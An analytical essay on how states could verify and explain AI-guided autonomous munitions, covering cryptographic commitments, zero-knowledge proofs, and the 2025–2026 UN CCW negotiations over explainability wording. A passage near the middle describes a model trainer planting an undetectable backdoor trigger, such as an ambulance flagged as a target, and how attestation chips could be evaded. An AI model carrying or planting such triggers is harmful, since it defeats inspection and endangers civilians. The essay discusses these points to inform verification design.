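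A matching fingerprint does not show that the record was true when the army made it. An army could stage a video of an operator pressing a button and deposit its fingerprint. A deposit deadline of a few minutes or a tamper-resistant recorder in the control station would make staging harder. If the army deposited nothing for an attack that plainly happened, the missing fingerprint would be evidence against the army.

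The munition fits this scheme badly because it has no operator's decision to record. However, before each launch the army could deposit fingerprints of the detector's weights, the search area and the time limit. After the strike on the patrol vehicle, it could disclose the fingerprinted files and show that the order covered only its own side of the border. This would be good evidence of an accident if the rival believed that the munition had carried those settings.

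The right to challenge may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no state requested one in the first 25 years. A state with unlimited challenges might use them to collect its rival's records, so a treaty would probably need a yearly limit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a record still reveals its contents to inspectors. With a zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

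Suppose the rival wants to know whether the munition's detector would mistake the rival's civilian vehicles for armour. It sends the army 10,000 pictures of its buses, tractors and ambulances. The army has already published a commitment to the detector's weights, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The army's software runs the detector on the pictures in private and writes every addition and multiplication as an equation. It then combines the equations' errors into one polynomial, which is zero everywhere if every equation holds.

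The rival's software checks that polynomial at one random point out of $p$. A polynomial of degree $d$ that is not zero everywhere is zero at at most $d$ points, so a false calculation passes with probability at most $d/p$. With a degree of one million and $10^{76}$ possible points, that limit is 1 in $10^{70}$. Random numbers mixed into the calculation hide the weights. The rival learns that the detector flagged fewer than, say, 100 of its 10,000 vehicles, but not which ones.

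The army would have to control what the rival may ask. If the rival could submit pictures of its own tanks under different camouflage nets, it would learn which net best hides them from the system. A sensible agreement would allow only pictures of civilian objects and very few rounds of questions.

These proofs take far more computation than running the model. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for a munition in flight but fast enough after an incident. The army could prove that the committed detector, given the last frame, had scored the patrol vehicle above the threshold, without releasing the weights or the frame.

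Such a proof confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the pictures resemble a battlefield. It also cannot rule out deception by the people who trained the model. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a hidden trigger that no practical amount of testing would find. A detector could ignore all 10,000 vehicles and still flag an ambulance as a target if its roof had a particular pattern.

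The biggest gap is that the proof covers the model the army committed to, but the munition may carry a different one. The munition may also have a second computer, a lower threshold or a program that ignores the detector. The proof also doesn't show that the last frame came from the munition's camera.

Engineers can narrow this gap with a secure chip that calculates a fingerprint of the software when the munition starts and signs it with a secret key. But the army owns the munition, so it could spend years attacking the chip, or install another computer that the chip does not monitor. The two sides would also have to agree on who makes the chip. The rival would not trust one built by the army, and the army would fear that one built by the rival could spy on it or disable the weapon.

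Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed firing neutrons through the object onto detectors that the owner had secretly preloaded, so that a genuine warhead would produce a uniform result and reveal nothing about its design. Their method works because a warhead is defined by its materials and shape, which its owner cannot change quickly. A drone's software can be changed between flights, so inspectors would have to repeat the check at every launch, and a state at war would not let them near the launcher.

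## What have states promised about explaining these weapons?

States have made public promises about how well people will understand their weapons, including states that would never let a rival inspect their launchers. Most of these promises concern the state's own commanders, operators and engineers. A UN draft of July 2026 went further than most by requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but those words were removed within two months.

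### National policies and voluntary declarations

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO agreed on a similar set in October 2021. Britain published its own principles in 2022, and its Ministry of Defence turned them into internal rules, JSP 936, in 2024. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023.

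Other promises are open to any state. The United States launched its Political Declaration on the military use of AI in 2023. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each produced a document, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026.

| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, its development and its operation, to an "appropriate" degree | Department policy |
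| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trained operators and "relevant personnel" | Operators: the interface. Personnel: technologies and data sources, which must be "explainable" | Binds the department, which can change it |
| NATO principles (2021) | Not specified | AI applications, which must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs, "appropriately" | Binds the ministry, which can change it |
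| Political Declaration (2023) | Personnel who use a system or approve its use | Its capabilities and limitations, "sufficiently" | None |
| REAIM's Seoul document (2024) | "Relevant personnel" | Outputs, which they should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" | None |

In these texts, states promise what Marijan calls internal transparency. None of the texts gives a right to an explanation to the public, rival governments or the people a weapon harms.

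The American directive uses the word "explainable", but applies it to "technologies and data sources". An engineer could arguably satisfy it by explaining how image networks work and where the training pictures came from, without knowing why the munition's detector mistook a hay baler for an armoured vehicle. The British rules and the Seoul document go further because they cover a system's outputs. The Seoul document oddly calls for people to be able to trust those outputs, although a commander also has to know when to distrust them.

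An official who ignores the directive or JSP 936 can face discipline, but neither document gives a victim's relatives or another state a right they can enforce. The directive's 2023 wording may also change, because the update ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September.

Voluntary declarations can lose support too. The United States endorsed the documents from the first two REAIM summits but not the one from A Coruña, which only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed. China did not endorse it either.

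### The UN text of December 2025

The UN talks could in principle produce something firmer. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts was to agree on the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group works by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 parties can block an agreement. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected possible points of agreement in a draft that he kept revising.

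Under the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that the capabilities and limitations of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood". They would do this by testing the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and by training and instructing commanders and operators. They should also provide "understandable" interfaces, but the text does not use the word "explainable".

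So people would understand the munition through its test results, without anyone having to interpret its detector. A commander who knew that haze triples the misidentification rate would understand one of the munition's limitations in this sense.

The December text also relies on limits to make weapons predictable. The people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately", including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The munition's limits of 100 square kilometres and 40 minutes are examples, and they work even if the detector is opaque. Another provision is meant to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission.

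One paragraph prohibited, rather than merely advised against, the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It referred to effects but not the reasons for them, so an army could comply by showing good trial results for the place and weather in which it wanted to attack.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA, 2026). By then the text had become more demanding. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in that draft that required a weapon's operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph, arguing that, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate,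 it put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

Delegations debated the paragraph on 2 September, in a session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The transcripts of these sessions are unofficial and come from speech-recognition software. They are good evidence of what a delegation wanted, but not of its exact words.

Mexico welcomed the terms because it thought they made the text more consistent and gave human control and accountability a foundation people could understand. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability and also mention the traceability and explainability of a weapon's effects, which it considered essential for complying with IHL. Spain and Panama also supported the paragraph. Ukraine, which is fighting a war where both sides use such weapons, defended predictability and reliability as common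 sense, since any responsible user would want them.

Australia was willing to accept the terms with a qualifier. It noted that they have separate technical meanings, and said the important question is whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. Singapore and Japan also supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", partly because the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard a weapon would have to meet. Their concern is fair, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and an unqualified requirement would either ban every weapon or soon become meaningless.

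Britain said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It wanted "sufficiently" added before "predictable", and it wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It preferred to drop "traceable" because it considered the word close in meaning to "explainable". It understood traceability as the reconstruction of a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs.

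Dropping "traceable" would have lost something useful, because an army can keep records of a strike even if it cannot explain the system's score. A duty to keep those records is also easy to check, because an investigator can see whether the last frame was saved.

Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, noted that delegations understood the four labels differently and suggested avoiding the dispute by writing their substance into other paragraphs. The ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate already covered predictability. For traceability, Utrecht proposed a new sentence under which states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. That sentence would probably have helped investigators more than the word "traceable" alone.

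### What the adopted report kept

The next morning the chair presented a revised draft to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had kept the disputed terms and clarified what they required. Under what he called a small amendment to the same paragraph, states would have to ensure only that people can understand a weapon, since states can hardly ensure that people actually do understand it.

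Switzerland called this draft a minimum and warned against further deletions. France, Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it. The United States was broadly positive but wanted the text to state legal rules accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal rule. Russia asked for more work on the passages it had only just seen.

The group formally adopted its report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version dropped the four terms, as well as references to ethical considerations and to design and development. It blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but does not say who objected to the four terms.

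The report kept the word "understood", but in the weaker form. A week later, the chair presented the report to the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and said it still required that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

Suppose an army's test centre has a file showing that haze triples a munition's misidentification rate, but the commander who launches the munition never receives it. The army has failed under the December wording, "are understood", because she does not understand the munition's limits. Under the later wording, "can be understood", it could argue that it has complied, because anyone who read the file would understand them. The chair was right that no state can guarantee what a commander understands, but an army can examine her on the file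 before it lets her launch anything, as air forces examine pilots.

If the United States did object to "explainable", it rejected a word that appears in its own directive. It would still have had a reason to keep the word out of an international text, because other governments could hold it to that wording, whereas the Pentagon can interpret and revise its directive as it likes.

Losing the references to design and development may do as much harm as losing "explainable". Engineers can add a recorder, or train a detector that scores named concepts, much more easily while they are designing the munition, and an obligation that begins with use would not apply at that stage.

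### Understanding a system with changing parts

The report's definition covers combinations of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can find and attack a target without a human operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The chair thought the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts this because sensors, software and weapons on a network can work together loosely, and their roles in finding, checking or attacking a target may change from one attack to the next.

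Suppose a surveillance drone spots a vehicle, software at headquarters matches it to a target class, and a munition dives at it with no human involved. Ten minutes later, a different drone and a different program perform the first two steps. On Sari's reading, each combination may be a separate autonomous weapon system, and nobody could list them all in advance. The army may have tested every component but not that drone and program together. It would then be hard to claim that people can understand the anticipated effects.

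The munition itself is clearly covered. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that a system counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack.

At the same session, Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and that the report creates no new legal obligations. On sharing, the December draft had only encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and trade secrets.

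Turkey's reading has more serious consequences for armies that import their weapons, and Turkey is a major exporter of armed drones. A buyer can run its own trials, but without the training data it can't tell which terrain or vehicles the seller's engineers never photographed. It would have to insist on that information in the contract, and a small state may not have the bargaining power to do so.

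### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC has wanted more than this since 2021, when it recommended banning autonomous weapons with effects that "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". If the "and" means that a weapon has to meet all three requirements, the munition could be illegal even in the conditions where its trials went best, because its engineers can predict its error rate but cannot explain its choices. But if "explained" refers only to effects, a commander might meet that requirement by explaining that the detector tends to mistake balers for armour on wet ground.

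States that oppose new rules argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. A weapon with unforeseeable effects may already be unlawful, but the ICRC says a new instrument should spell out what existing law requires of these weapons and go beyond it where necessary.

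The British point about undefined terms also counts against the proposal, since a ban needs a clearer boundary than a recommendation does. A strict explanation requirement could force an army to replace an opaque detector with one that is easier to interpret but leads to more civilians being hit. Predictability is easier to defend as a legal condition because tests can show whether a weapon meets it.

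The ICRC seems to have moved in this direction. In August 2026 it called the draft's ban essential, though that ban depended on whether a weapon's effects could be anticipated and limited. Explainability appeared only in a separate requirement. After the November conference, the ICRC asked for a prohibition of "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, according to Anews.

Two other ICRC proposals would reduce the need for explanations. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A detector can recognise a bus, but the image may not show whether soldiers are still using it, and explaining the detector's score would not settle that. A tank's status as a military objective is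 much less likely to change. The adopted elements appear to contain neither rule, since the July draft omitted both and later changes mostly weakened the text.

### How much is "sufficient"?

The qualifiers in these texts don't specify what an army should measure, what level is good enough or who decides. Suppose an army is choosing between two detectors for the valley with 500 civilian vehicles and 10 armoured ones, and each detector finds 95% of armoured vehicles. In tests, detector A misidentified 500 of 50,000 civilian vehicles, so its misidentification rate is between about 0.9% and 1.1%, and civilian vehicles will make up between 32% and 36% of its detections in the valley. Detector B misidentified none, but the army tested it on only 299 civilian vehicles. Its true rate could be anything up to about 1%, so the civilian share of its detections could be anywhere from 0 to 34%.

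Detector A is much more predictable, but B is probably safer. An army could claim to have kept the promise with either, because "sufficiently predictable" could mean a narrow range of uncertainty or a low expected number of mistakes. The first meaning would lead it to choose A and hit a civilian vehicle in about one launch in three, while the second would lead it to choose B on little evidence.

Australia's suggestion is better than "sufficiently" alone because it specifies what the predictability is for. If a weapon must be predictable enough for a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful, she can ask whether a 34% civilian share would be excessive for the advantage she expects. She would still have to make a judgement, but it is one she is already legally required to make.

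Vague words are also normal in the law of war. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm, and lawyers have worked out what these words mean through military manuals, court judgments and public argument about particular attacks. "Sufficiently explainable" could gain a meaning in the same way if states showed each other how they apply it. Britain told the September session that the paragraph on legal reviews was particularly valuable for the voluntary exchange of practice. But as long as states keep most of their reviews secret, each will decide for itself what is sufficient.

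An army that kept all these promises would have to test the munition in realistic conditions, train its commanders, tell them the weapon's limits and give operators a screen they can read. That would be an improvement on relying on the manufacturer's claims. But the army would not have to tell a dead farmer's family why the munition dived at his tractor, and it could keep using a detector whose mistakes its engineers cannot explain. Only the British rules and the Seoul document, which mention outputs, give much reason to object to using such a detector, and the words "appropriately" and "adequately" leave room for disagreement.

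### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, according to Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Majority support could not decide the matter, because the review conference also works by consensus.

The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate for the group of experts. The group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a legally binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

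Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says that Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, while the United States hesitated to commit to a binding protocol. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. But it reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, so it leaves the position of several of these governments unclear.

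The experts can restore any of the deleted terms if nobody objects. Utrecht's sentence about keeping records may have the best chance, because it doesn't require states to agree on what "explainable" means or disclose anything to other states. States that want a stronger text could also negotiate a binding treaty elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and require explainability in it. But Russia and the United States never joined that ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too.
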